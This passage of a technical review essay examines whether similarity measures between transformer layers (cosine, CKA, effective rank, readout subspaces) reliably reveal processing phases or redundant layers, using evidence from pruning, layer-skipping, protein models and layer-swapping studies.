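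"Stable" is also relative here. An orthogonal update has to be three quarters as long as the state to produce a cosine of 0.80, which is typical of their middle phase. Shao and colleagues would have called a layer idle only if its cosine were above 0.95. One figure caption in the paper, about a different result, includes the phrase "mock data", so I would want an independent replication before relying on the exact numbers.

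*CAST* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of CKA that replaces the dot product with a similarity that falls off with distance. The study ran Wikipedia text through GPT-2, the encoder RoBERTa, Llama-3.2-1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It reports that the CKA matrix divides into three phases, feature extraction, compression and specialisation, but gives neither a rule for placing the boundaries nor the CKA values on either side. According to the caption for the plot of neighbouring layers, CKA peaks at the phase boundaries. Similarity should dip at a boundary, so the plot may show something else.

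The paper gives numbers for another measure, called effective rank, for each layer of GPT-2. The researchers fitted the linear map that best predicts a layer's output states from its input states, then counted the map's singular values above a small fraction of the largest.

| GPT-2 layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 683 | 740 | 728 | 323 | 357 | 384 | 419 | 468 | 540 | 628 | 711 | 756 |

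There is an obvious drop in rank between layers 3 and 4. After that the rank climbs by 27 to 88 per layer, with no second edge that would separate compression from specialisation. Based on these numbers, I think GPT-2 has one boundary followed by a gradual recovery. The drop remains when the threshold changes, but its size varies, because the rank of layer 4 ranges from 64 to 507 while that of the first two layers hardly changes. But when Fu and colleagues repeated the analysis with non-linear features of the states, the rank stayed high throughout.

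The names for GPT-2's layers, such as "syntax analysis" and "semantic core", come from earlier research. The similarity measurements would fit other names equally well.

### Two breakpoints by construction

Lombardo and colleagues have the most careful procedure of the three. They don't compare hidden states directly. For each layer they train a lens, a map that corrects the state so that the final readout gives nearly the same prediction as the complete model:

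$$\tilde h_l=(I+A_l)h_l+b_l$$

If $A_l$ and $b_l$ are zero, this is the logit lens. They take the $k$ input directions that $A_l$ changes most strongly, and treat the subspace that these directions span as the location of the predictive information. To compare the subspaces of neighbouring layers, they average the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on:

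$$\mathrm{RSS}_l=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos\theta_i$$

RSS (readout subspace similarity) is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones, but its chance level depends on the subspace dimension $k$. When there are many coordinates, two random subspaces score about 0.08 if $k$ is 1% of the number of coordinates, 0.33 if it is 15% and 0.64 if it is 50%. A score of 0.6 can therefore indicate strong alignment when $k$ is small, but is no better than chance when $k$ is half the number of coordinates.

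RSS rises, levels off and then falls with depth in all eight models. Lombardo and colleagues assign an average of 19.8% of the depth to the first phase, 59.0% to the second and 21.2% to the third. In their interpretation, the model first produces several candidates for the next token, then promotes one, and finally converts it into the form the unembedding requires.

To find the boundaries, they split the curve in the middle, draw a straight line between the end points of each half, and choose the layer where the curve is furthest from the line. This always gives exactly one boundary in each half. A perfectly smooth curve has two boundaries by this method as well. Take

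$$s(x)=1-|2x-1|^3$$

where $x$ is the depth as a fraction of the whole. In the first half, the line runs from 0 to 1, so its height is $2x$. With $v=1-2x$, the gap between curve and line is $v-v^3$, which is largest at $v=1/\sqrt3$, or $x=0.21$. By symmetry the second boundary is at 0.79. The method therefore divides this curve into phases of 21%, 58% and 21%, almost exactly the averages that they report, although nothing special happens at either boundary.

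The paper defends its choice of two breakpoints by showing that smooth curves with one peak fit RSS well, explaining at least 90% of the variance for most models and never less than 75%. But a good smooth fit is, if anything, evidence against sharp boundaries. The boundaries also barely moved when $k$ changed, but we would expect that from a smooth curve too. A more demanding test would allow any number of breaks, including zero, at any position, and choose the number that best predicts the curve on new text.

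How the phases change with model size is more informative, because the method doesn't determine it. If deeper models had a stretched version of the same curve, every phase would grow in proportion to depth. Based on the average shares, each additional layer would then add about 0.2 layers to the first phase, 0.6 to the second and 0.2 to the third. For Qwen2.5, the values were 0.11, 0.89 and 0.00. Its final phase had the same number of layers in small and large models, which a stretched curve can't explain. For OLMo 2, the values were 0.26, 0.62 and 0.11, which is close to stretching. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from eight models.

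The scaling result shows only that the additional layers in deeper models fall where RSS is high, which doesn't establish Lombardo and colleagues' conclusion that the models use most of these layers to decide between candidates. The lens results also give no sign of a switch from one kind of processing to another. The lens's top choice matched the model's final choice for roughly 20% to 33% of tokens after the first layer, and this share rose smoothly across both boundaries.

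The fall in RSS near the end may also come from noise in training the lenses. As the state approaches its final form, it needs less correction, and $A_l$ shrinks towards zero. RSS ignores the size of $A_l$, so it compares the leading directions of two very small matrices, and noise could easily change those directions. Training the same lenses twice with different random seeds would show how much of the fall is noise, since the two versions of each layer's subspace should agree if noise is small.

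### What an untrained network rules out

Of the three groups, only Pandey and colleagues report results for an untrained network. With random weights, the cosine similarity between neighbouring states stayed above 0.92 at every layer, so the three phases depend on training.

However, training changes many things at once, including the lengths of the updates. Suppose the updates point in random directions at right angles to the state, and are 2 times as long as the state in the early layers, 0.75 times in the middle layers and 1.1 times in the late layers. The cosines between the states before and after each update are then 0.45, 0.80 and 0.67, which fall within the three reported ranges. So a network that adds random vectors of suitable lengths would have the same three phases.

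A better control is therefore the baseline that keeps the measured update lengths but makes the updates orthogonal. If the phases still appear in this baseline, they reflect the relative size of the updates. They may still be interesting, but calling them encoding or elaboration would be odd, because the directions that carry the content don't affect the pattern.

A comparison with shuffled layers rules out fewer explanations than a comparison with random weights, because shuffling would destroy any curve that depends on depth, including the smooth rise in the coin-toss network.

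As a control, Lombardo and colleagues could train lenses on a network with random weights. Their method would still find two breakpoints, so they would have to compare the height and shape of the curves with those from the trained network. For CKA, the control also needs the correction for small samples.

None of these controls deals with the first token. For most prompts, Pandey and colleagues averaged the states of all tokens before computing cosines, and the prompts were short. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens. The first token's state has length 1,000 and never changes, while a layer replaces the other nine states, each of length 50, with unrelated states of the same length. The mean state before the layer would still have a cosine of 0.98 with the mean state after it. The middle phase's cosines of 0.70 to 0.85 are too low for this extreme case, but a weaker version of the same effect is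 still possible. Pandey and colleagues don't report a run without the first token.

Some of the prompts were single words, such as "cat" or "eagle". If the tokenizer adds no start marker, such a word can be the first token. The cosine is then measured at the position whose states differ most from those in the rest of a text. Repeating the analysis on ordinary sentences with the first token removed would show how much this affects the results.

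### Other measures and other boundaries

GPT-2 allows a direct comparison, because two of the groups studied it.

| Measure in GPT-2 | Result | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of neighbouring states (Pandey and colleagues) | low, then higher, then slightly lower | boundaries placed after 3 and 9 |
| Angle between successive updates (Pandey and colleagues) | largest | 2 to 5 |
| Clustering of word categories (Pandey and colleagues) | strongest | 9 and 10 |
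| Effective rank of the fitted map (Fu and colleagues) | sudden drop, then steady rise | drop between 3 and 4 |

Something does seem to change around layer 3, where the cosine rises and the rank drops. The evidence for the second boundary is much less consistent, because the rank rises steadily past layer 9 and the categories are most distinct just where the middle phase ends.

Measures of dimension are harder to reconcile. Lombardo and colleagues measured how spread out the hidden states are, and found that their effective rank grew in the early layers and then stayed roughly level. Fu and colleagues measured the map between layers and found low values in the middle of GPT-2. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found low entropy in middle layers, but their result depends heavily on the first token. These findings needn't conflict, because the measures differ, but this also makes it easy to choose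 a measure that supports either the claim that the middle layers compress or the claim that they expand.

Intrinsic dimension is a further candidate. It is the number of coordinates that one would need to describe the states locally, so a curve has dimension 1 in any space. The usual estimators use the distances from a point to its nearest neighbours. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the distances to the nearest and second nearest, the simplest estimate for one point is

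$$\hat d=\frac{1}{\log(T_2/T_1)}$$

In a space of many dimensions, a point's nearest neighbours tend to be about equally far away. If the second neighbour is 10% further away than the first, the estimated dimension is 10.5, and if it is 1% further away, the estimate is 100.

Researchers have repeatedly found that estimates of intrinsic dimension rise in early layers and fall later. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues as an example of work that interprets these patterns as emerging abstractions or phase transitions. On this view, the layers with high estimates form a high-dimensional middle phase.

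They object that the true dimension can't rise from layer to layer, and they prove this for the local dimension. The proof relies on the fact that nearly every component of a neural network is Lipschitz, which means that it stretches the distance between two inputs by no more than some fixed factor. Such a map can flatten a surface into a curve but can't turn a curve into a surface. Yet when they ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, the estimates rose, especially in the early layers. A constant underestimate can't explain this, because the estimates would then still stay the same or fall.

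A language model has only finitely many possible input texts up to a given length, so its hidden states at any layer form a finite set, which has dimension 0.

The theorem shows that the estimates don't measure dimension in this strict sense, but I think they may still measure something. A thread crumpled into a ball is still one-dimensional, but if we sample 10,000 points from it, each point will have neighbours in all directions, and the estimate will be well above 1. Similarly, a rise in the estimate across layers may mean that the sampled texts have neighbours in more directions. That would be a real change in the geometry, but it would depend on how many texts we sample and which ones. The estimate doesn't support calling it a higher-dimensional phase.

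Predictions from intermediate layers give another picture. In the models Lombardo and colleagues studied, the logit lens agreed with the final choice for about 1% of tokens in the first phase, 3% to 10% in the second and 30% to 50% in the third, which looks like a late boundary. The trained lens shows no boundary when applied to the same states. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens starts to approach the final prediction around the middle of the network. Where the transition appears therefore depends on the readout and the model, even among measures that all concern the same output.

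### What agreement would establish

If cosine similarity, CKA and effective rank all changed abruptly at layer 12, we could be fairly confident that layer 12 alters the states in some unusual way. The agreement would be much weaker evidence about what the layers before and after it do, because one event can affect all three measures. A very large update lowers the cosine between the states before and after it, and also lowers CKA if it varies between inputs. The appearance of massive activations in an early layer could affect all three measures, and this may be what happens around layer 3 of GPT-2.

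Sometimes the agreement is partly a matter of definition. Lombardo and colleagues note that the logit lens improves in the same phase in which RSS falls. But $A_l$ is the correction that the logit lens omits, so the logit lens must become accurate when $A_l$ becomes small. The improvement is therefore not independent evidence of the final phase.

Agreement between measures would be stronger evidence if the measures had different weaknesses. For example, a boundary between phases might appear in the cosine similarities of individual tokens, excluding the first token, as well as in debiased CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. If it also stayed at the same layer for new texts and for a model trained from another random seed, outliers and small samples would be poor explanations for it. Even then, we would not know what the phases on either side do until someone changed the layers and observed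 the effect, as Lombardo and colleagues and Pandey and colleagues both acknowledge.

Lee and colleagues ran such a test on spans of layers chosen with CKA. They compared six base models with versions trained for reasoning. For each model, they reduced the matrix of CKA scores to one coordinate per layer and selected the span whose coordinates differed most between the two versions. These spans contained 15% to 35% of the layers. They mark a difference between two models rather than a phase within one, but the method for finding them is similar.

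They then copied the weights of each span from the reasoning model into an instruction-tuned model of the same architecture, without further training. Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points on the 87 mathematics problems used to find the spans, and by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two sets of competition problems. Copying equally wide spans that didn't overlap the chosen one lowered accuracy on average. In all 18 combinations of model and problem set, the chosen span did better than the average of the other positions. This is good evidence that these spans matter for mathematical reasoning, although accuracy on one competition set fell in two of the six models.

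The location of the span depended heavily on the inputs. When Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis on two sets of competition problems, the new span overlapped the original in two of six models for one set and in none for the other. The new spans were also less useful. Tested on the problems used to find them, they beat the average of three random grafts in three of six models for one set and one of six for the other, compared with five of six for the original problems. The same computation on CKA scores had selected all of these spans, and only grafting them showed which were useful.

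## Does a layer that changes the state little matter little? Evidence from removing layers

Pruning shrinks a trained model by deleting parts of it. Much pruning research treats a layer as redundant if the cosine between its input and output states is high, because removing a layer whose output was identical to its input would change nothing. Choosing layers this way works much better than choosing them at random, but removing an individual layer with a high cosine often makes the model noticeably worse.

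### From small changes to removable layers

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer by its Block Influence, which is one minus the average cosine between its input and output states:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l=1-\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(h_{l-1},h_l)\right]$$

Deleting the layers with the lowest Block Influence scores removed about a quarter of the parameters from four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The models kept 85% to 92% of their average score on 13 benchmarks. These percentages overstate how much ability the models kept, because a model can score well above zero on multiple-choice questions by guessing. In the same comparison, a different pruning method brought Baichuan2-7B close to random guessing on most benchmarks, but the model still kept 45% of its score. If we count that 45% as zero, pruning by Block Influence preserved about 73% of Baichuan2-7B's ability rather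 than 85%.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) remove the block of consecutive layers with the smallest angular distance between the states before and after it, measured at the last token of each text. They reason that without layer $l$, layer $l+1$ receives $h_{l-1}$ instead of $h_l$, and if the two states are nearly equal, it should make nearly the same update as before. They expected late layers to be the safest to remove, because fewer layers remain to pass on the disturbance.

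They then "healed" the pruned models with a little further training. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions, collapsed to the level of guessing only after roughly half its layers were removed. The threshold was about 35% for Mistral 7B and 20% for Qwen models.

*Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (2024) infers that a layer is less important when the cosine between its input and output is higher. It also reports that ranking layers by cosine gives the same selection whatever pre-training text is used. According to *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026), He and colleagues (2024) drew heat maps of the cosine for many datasets and found that the same layers always looked unimportant. The inference is still in use. Shao and colleagues follow Men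 and Gromov in labelling some layers "idle", and they say these layers add little or no new information.

The argument from similar inputs assumes that the remaining layers don't enlarge the difference. Suppose removing a layer changes the next layer's input by 2%, and each of the 30 layers above it enlarges the difference by 10%. The final difference is about 35%, but the cosine at the removed layer depends only on the initial 2%.

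### What the pruned models could still do

Whether a pruned model does "about as well" depends on the test. Men and colleagues removed 27% of the layers from a compressed version of Llama 2 7B. Its MMLU accuracy barely changed, from 43.2% to 43.4%, but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8, which means that the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell to about a fifth of its earlier value. To answer an MMLU question, the model only has to prefer the right option to three others, so its probabilities can get much worse without lowering its accuracy. Pruning does more harm when the model has to write text. Removing the same share of layers from the uncompressed model reduced its score for summarising news articles from 19.4 to 0.7.

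Gromov and colleagues found a similar split. As they removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed flat and then collapsed, while the error in predicting the next token (after healing) rose smoothly over the same range. Removing any number of layers harmed performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description.

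Choosing which layers to remove by cosine may also work simply because late layers are easier to remove than early ones. When Gromov and colleagues ignored the angles and deleted the deepest layers except the last, the healed models did nearly as well as those pruned by angle. Men and colleagues found that removing layers from the top down preserved MMLU accuracy but gave relatively poor perplexity, so cosine does improve on depth alone when we measure how well the model predicts text.

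The last layer is an exception to any rule based on depth. Deleting it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 13.4. Most of that increase came from losing the MLP, since deleting the MLP alone raised perplexity to 12.4 and deleting attention alone raised it only to 7.7. Men and colleagues suggest that the last MLP is effectively part of the unembedding.

### Similar states and unused depth

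*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) summarizes the similarity between a whole model's layers in a single number, effective depth, and warns against the easy mistake of treating a low value as evidence that layers are redundant. The measure averages CKA over all pairs of layers at each distance, then combines these averages with weights. This reduces to one divided by the average entry of the layer similarity matrix. Effective depth therefore equals the number of layers if their states are all unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike.

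Suppose a network starts from zero and its updates are uncorrelated with each other but vary in the same directions and by the same amount. The CKA between layers $l$ and $m$ (with $l<m$) is then $l/m$. It was $\sqrt{l/m}$ in the coin-toss network because each update there had a coordinate to itself. Averaging the whole matrix gives an effective depth of

$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

which is below 2 however many layers there are. A 32-layer model with an effective depth of 1.3 may seem to waste 30 of its layers, but 32 unrelated updates would score only 1.94.

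Gahtan and colleagues measured 16 language models, and 15 of them fell 20% to 44% below this reference. Correlations between the updates largely explained the gap, while unequal update lengths and the persistence of the initial state did not. Correlated updates are not necessarily redundant, because a layer that adds more of a feature already present can still change which token scores highest.

### A small change that decides the answer

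Hinostroza and colleagues prove that a layer can barely change the state and still be essential. For any set of distinct inputs with labels, they construct a transformer that classifies every input correctly but misclassifies every one when the layer that changes the state least is removed. The cosine similarity between that layer's input and output can be arbitrarily close to 1.

A simple version of their construction has three coordinates and three layers. The classifier chooses class A if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and it doesn't use the third. Every input starts at (0, 1, 0), and the correct answer is always A.

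| Layer | What it does | State afterwards | Cosine with its input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds 100 to the third coordinate | (0, 1, 100) | 0.01 |
| 2 | adds 1 to the first coordinate | (1, 1, 100) | 0.99995 |
| 3 | adds 100 times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 100 from the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.01 |

Cosine ranks layer 2 as by far the least important. Without it, however, the first coordinate is still zero when it reaches layer 3, so multiplying it has no effect. The final state is (0, 1, 0), and the answer changes to B. Layer 1 turns the state by 89 degrees, but deleting it gives (101, 1, −100), which is still class A.

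This is possible because layer 3 amplifies a small change, and layers 1 and 3 make large changes in a direction that the classifier ignores. Layer 2's cosine is high because of the ignored coordinate. If that coordinate were zero, the state would be (0, 1, 0), and the same update would turn it by 45 degrees. RMSNorm wouldn't prevent the failure, since rescaling the state leaves a zero coordinate at zero.

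The theorem shows what is possible. A trained model may contain nothing so extreme, but milder versions of both ingredients seem likely. A hidden state has to support every prediction the model might make, so on a yes/no question much of it is probably irrelevant to the answer. A large change in the irrelevant part then affects a layer's score far more than a small change in the relevant part does.

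### How well cosine predicts the damage

To see how often this matters in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues removed one layer at a time from three open models with 32 layers each, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo. They measured accuracy on ten datasets, which included science questions, code, mathematics and web text. If $A$ is the full model's accuracy, $A_{-l}$ its accuracy without layer $l$ and $A_0$ the accuracy of guessing, their score is

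$$1-\frac{\max(A_{-l}-A_0,\,0)}{A-A_0}$$

A score of 0 means that removing the layer did not change accuracy, and 1 means that accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Negative scores mean that the model did better without the layer.

If the cosine score (one minus the cosine) predicted the loss of accuracy well, removing layers with higher scores would reduce accuracy more, and the correlation between the score and the change in accuracy would be close to −1. Leaving out the first two and last two layers, the correlation was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo. A straight-line prediction from the score could therefore explain 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation in the accuracy change (the squares of these correlations).

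OLMo's layer 16 is the clearest case where a layer looks unimportant by cosine similarity but isn't. Removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets and reduced performance on a set of hard science questions to chance. Hinostroza and colleagues think later layers amplify its small change. This is plausible, but removing the layer doesn't establish it, because a small update can also affect the output directly. Measuring how far the states with and without layer 16 diverge in later layers would distinguish the two explanations.

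They also report that cosine gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This is weaker evidence against cosine than it seems, because exact agreement is a strict standard even for a good measure. A random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong in 27 out of 28 cases on average, or 96.4%. If removing any one of 15 layers lowers accuracy by between 1% and 2%, their order will depend heavily on which questions are in the test.

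They found a failure rate of 53.6% when they counted only errors they regard as substantial. Whether this beats chance depends on how far from its true rank a layer must be placed to count as a substantial error. A random ranking would put a layer more than five places from its true rank in 65% of cases, more than seven in 54%, and more than ten in 39%. The correlations are therefore better evidence than either percentage.

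We should expect low correlations for two reasons. First, the cosine score is nearly the same for every dataset, while the effect of removal varies a lot. OLMo lost about 41% of its accuracy on mathematics without layer 14, but only about 1% on code. Removing layer 23 from Mistral improved its mathematics score by about 25% and lowered its code score by about 6%. A measure that hardly changes between tasks can't predict such differences, though it might still predict a layer's average importance. Second, leaving out the ends of the network makes the test harder, though this is the test needed to find out which middle layers matter. Men and colleagues plotted Block Influence against perplexity after removal and found a positive relationship, but the first and last layers, which are often critical, may have contributed much of it.

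The measure used to choose which layers to remove can change conclusions about a task. Gromov and colleagues inferred from results on GSM8K and HellaSwag that deeper layers are important for reasoning. When Hinostroza and colleagues pruned Llama 3 8B by cosine, they also saw both scores fall early. But when they repeatedly removed the layer whose loss did least harm on the task's training questions, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, and the GSM8K score dropped only slightly with two layers gone. So the model doesn't need every layer for HellaSwag, and part of the early decline came from removing the wrong ones.

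### Small late updates that matter now

Accuracy after removing a layer measures that layer's effect on the output. Csordás and colleagues also measured how skipping a layer affects later layers' updates. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping layers in the second half affected the current prediction but had little effect on later updates or future tokens. To isolate the effect on future tokens, the researchers chose a position in the text, skipped the layer only for tokens up to that position, and measured the effects only on tokens after it.

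The geometry only partly predicted the effects of removing layers. The cosine between neighbouring states was very high throughout, often close to 1, and was less informative than the updates. The relative size of the updates dropped sharply around the middle of the network, especially for attention, at about the depth where their cosine with the state turned positive. Layers in the second half did matter less for later computation, as this pattern might suggest, but they did not matter less for the current prediction.

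The difference makes sense because a long state limits how much an update can change the direction of the next layer's input, but not how much the update adds directly to a logit. A short update can also change which token the model ranks first when two are nearly tied. If both have a probability of 50%, raising one logit by 1 changes the probabilities to 73% and 27%.

I put more weight on the small effects than on the large ones, because Csordás and colleagues report the maximum over all tokens and prompts, not the average. They measure the change in the prediction as the length of the difference between the probability vectors with and without the layer. This length is largest, at 1.41, when the model switches from certainty about one token to certainty about another. One such token is enough to make a layer look as important as a layer that changes every prediction, so the finding that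 early and late layers matter equally may not hold on average. The small effect on later updates is more convincing, because even the most affected token changed little.

The architecture also explains part of the weak effect on future tokens. A layer can influence future tokens only through attention in the layers above it, so the last layer can't affect them. Some decline with depth is therefore inevitable. But the middle layers of Llama 3.1 70B still have about 40 layers of attention above them, so this doesn't explain a sharp drop there.

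In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's update from the input of only one later layer, to see which later layers directly use an earlier layer's result. When they looked only at effects on future tokens, they found a few strongly connected pairs of layers, which were not necessarily close together. Comparing neighbouring states would not reveal such a connection.

In Qwen 3 32B, unlike the other models, the early layers changed the state less than the late ones and did not seem to build on each other's results from earlier tokens. Around layer 40, the model began to combine information across tokens, and a single layer gathered most of what the earlier layers had stored. Judging those early layers by their effect on the next ten layers would have missed that the model uses their results much later.

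### Harder problems and deeper models

Csordás and colleagues intervened on layers and found no support for Shao and colleagues' suggestion that harder tasks leave fewer layers idle. They computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on future tokens. The score should rise if the model uses late layers more on harder problems. It didn't rise with the difficulty of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. They used only 20 examples at each level, so they could have missed a small effect.

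They also replaced the state of one token at one layer with an average state from many texts, which erases most of what is specific to that token. On an arithmetic problem in Llama 3.1 8B, erasing a token's state affected the answer only up to about the middle of the network. The numbers needed for later steps did not stay important into deeper layers, although we would expect them to if the model worked through the steps one after another.

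If more difficult problems don't use more depth, it is unclear what a deeper model gains from its extra layers. To investigate this, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, and measured the error

$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{large}}-f(h^{\text{small}})\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{large}}\rVert}$$

where $f$ is the fitted map. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as halfway up both models. They conclude that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

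I think this conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The maps compare hidden states, which accumulate everything earlier layers added, rather than the steps between them. Two models could represent similar things at a quarter and half of their depth but get from one to the other through different computations. The error also gives most weight to directions in which the states are large, so the smaller model could lack a new, low-amplitude feature without raising the error much. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that the result comes from one pair of models.

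### Protein models

Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, repeated the skipping experiments on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. They studied 26 models from seven families. Many of these fill in masked positions and can use information from both sides, so "future tokens" has no obvious meaning. For these models, they masked 15% of the positions, skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at masked positions where they had not skipped it.

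In most models, skipping late layers had little effect on later computation at the other positions, and the late layers also had similar states, as measured by CKA. In the ESM2 family, this pattern became clearer as the models grew from 35 million to 15 billion parameters.

This agreement could come from depth alone, because similarity may rise and influence may fall towards the end of a network for unrelated reasons. ESM3, which takes in protein structure as well as sequence, is the most informative case because its weakest effects and its most similar states were both mainly in the earliest layers. This is better evidence of a link between similarity and weak influence than another model with the usual pattern would be, although it comes from only one model family.

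Siji and colleagues used a trained lens to read predictions from each layer of ESM2. In the larger models, agreement with the final top choice rose most in the last layers, so the top prediction was still changing at depths where skipping a layer hardly affected other positions. This fits the results for Llama 3.1 70B, but it is hard to reconcile with Siji and colleagues' claim that late layers mainly adjust confidence.

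### Why cosine remains useful for pruning

For someone who wants a smaller model, cosine has the advantage of speed. One pass over the sample texts gives the cosine score for every layer, whereas testing removal takes a separate pass for each layer. Hinostroza and colleagues took about 9 minutes to prune a quarter of Llama 3 8B with cosine and 4.6 hours with their accuracy score. They estimate that pruning half of a 70-billion-parameter model with the accuracy score would take between 1 and 8.5 days on two high-end processors.

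Cosine similarity is also robust when no task is specified. The table gives the average accuracy of Llama 3 8B on eight benchmarks with a quarter of the model removed. The full model scores 70.0%.

| Data used to choose the layers | Cosine | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| each benchmark's own training questions | 59.5% | 67.5% |
| a mixture of all eight training sets | 60.1% | 65.0% |
| general web text | 59.7% | 50.2% |

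With general web text, cosine was the best of the methods compared. The accuracy score was at a disadvantage because it tested only the last token of each passage. But ranking layers by perplexity also did worse than cosine (52.7%), so that disadvantage probably doesn't fully explain the result. A layer's effect on one kind of text may not predict its effect on another well.

Choosing layers by cosine also worked far better than choosing them at random. Removing a random quarter of the layers left an average accuracy of 37.5%, close to guessing. This comparison somewhat favors cosine, because a random choice of eight layers out of 32 has a 44% chance of including the first or last layer. Random removal from the middle layers would be a fairer baseline.

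Fine-tuning the models after pruning, called healing, made the choice of measure matter less. After healing on each benchmark's training questions, the models pruned by cosine and by accuracy scored 72.6% and 73.2%, compared with 62.7% for random removal. The gap between cosine and accuracy was larger with half the layers removed, when they scored 53.6% and 60.9%.

However, healed models, which are fine-tuned after layers are removed, are poor evidence of what those layers did. The two best ones scored higher than the original because they had learned the benchmarks during fine-tuning. Their success shows that the remaining layers can learn to do without the missing ones, but the missing layers may still have contributed before they were removed.

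### What removal gets wrong

A large drop in accuracy after removing a layer can exaggerate what that layer contributes. The layers above it receive states unlike any that occurred in training, and they may fail for that reason alone. For example, removing the layer that produces the massive activations in Llama 2 7B would probably make that layer look essential to understanding each text, although the model does almost as well when we replace those activations with their averages.

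Removal can also understate a layer's importance. Suppose "London" has a score of 3, and two layers each add 5 to the score for "Paris", which is otherwise 0. If only one of these layers is removed, "Paris" still wins by 5 to 3, so each layer appears irrelevant when tested alone. But "Paris" loses if both are removed. A similar error occurs if a later layer's output changes in a way that compensates for the removed layer.

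Hinostroza and colleagues found signs of such interactions when they pruned Mistral step by step on mathematics problems. After they removed layer 23, layer 31 became less important. They speculate that layer 31 had been correcting harm done by layer 23. Layer 17 was moderately important at first but became highly important after they removed several later layers.

The effect of removing several layers together is therefore not the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed the eight layers with the lowest initial scores all at once, Mistral's accuracy on these problems was 22%. When they recalculated the scores after each removal, they chose a different set of eight, and accuracy was 44%. Even this procedure may miss the best set, because it never restores a removed layer.

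Replacing a layer's update with its average over many texts would be less disruptive than removing it, because the layers above would receive something closer to their usual input. The loss in accuracy would then depend more on what the layer contributes to the particular text. This wouldn't solve the problem of the two layers that both make "Paris" more likely, which can be revealed only by removing them together.

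## Do similar layers do the same work? Evidence from swapping and replacing layers

A bright block in a layer similarity matrix invites two claims: that the layers' hidden states are alike, and that the layers compute the same mapping. The matrix measures only the similarity of the states. Suppose every state starts as $(100, x, 0, 0)$, where $x$ is 1 or −1, and two layers change it:

- Layer 1 adds the second coordinate to the third, which gives $(100, x, x, 0)$.
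- Layer 2 adds the product of the second and third coordinates to the fourth, which gives $(100, x, x, 1)$.

Any two of these three states have a cosine of at least 0.9999, yet one layer copies and the other multiplies. If we replace layer 2 with a copy of layer 1, the result is $(100, x, 2x, 0)$, and the value in the fourth coordinate is lost. Layers that compute the same mapping can also produce dissimilar states. If two layers each rotate every state by 90 degrees, the cosine between their output states is 0.

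### What copying and swapping test

In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) distinguishes two tests of whether layers are equivalent. Replacement overwrites one layer's weights with a copy of another's. Interchange swaps the two layers' positions, so both still run. Garcia measures the effect of each as the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the change.

Some algebra shows how different these tests are. Let $f$ and $g$ be the functions that two neighbouring layers use to compute their updates. The original network turns $h$ into $h+f(h)+g(h+f(h))$. If we overwrite the second layer with the first, the state changes by

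$$f(h')-g(h'),\qquad h'=h+f(h)$$

which is the difference between the updates that the two layers make for the same input. If we swap the layers instead, the original and the new state differ by

$$\big[g(h+f(h))-g(h)\big]-\big[f(h+g(h))-f(h)\big]$$

Each bracket measures how much one layer's update depends on the other's. Both are zero if neither layer reads what the other writes. For example, swapping a layer that adds 1 to the third coordinate with one that adds 1 to the fourth doesn't change the output, although the two layers compute different mappings. A harmless swap is therefore only weak evidence that two layers compute the same mapping. Since swapping identical layers has no effect, a harmful swap is conclusive evidence that their mappings differ.

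Replacement is the better test, but we have to compare it with skipping the layer, since a copy might do little harm only because the layer it overwrites did little. If the original layer's update and the copy's update are equally long and have a cosine of $c$, replacement causes an error of $\sqrt{2-2c}$ times the length of an update, while skipping causes an error equal to that length. Replacement therefore causes a smaller error than skipping only if $c$ is above 0.5. If the updates are at right angles, the error from replacement is 1.41 times as large as the error from skipping.

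### One shared block for each phase

In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) tried to infer shared computation from similar states. They studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. For every pair of layers, they computed the cosine between each token's states at the two layers and averaged the results. In many different models, the matrix of these averages showed a few blocks of consecutive layers with similar states.

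Jacobs and colleagues point out that such blocks don't guarantee that the layers are functionally equivalent. They propose the block-recurrent hypothesis, which holds that a few blocks, each applied several times in a row, can reproduce the states of a trained vision transformer. If $f_\ell(x)$ is the table of token states after layer $\ell$ for image $x$, the hypothesis requires

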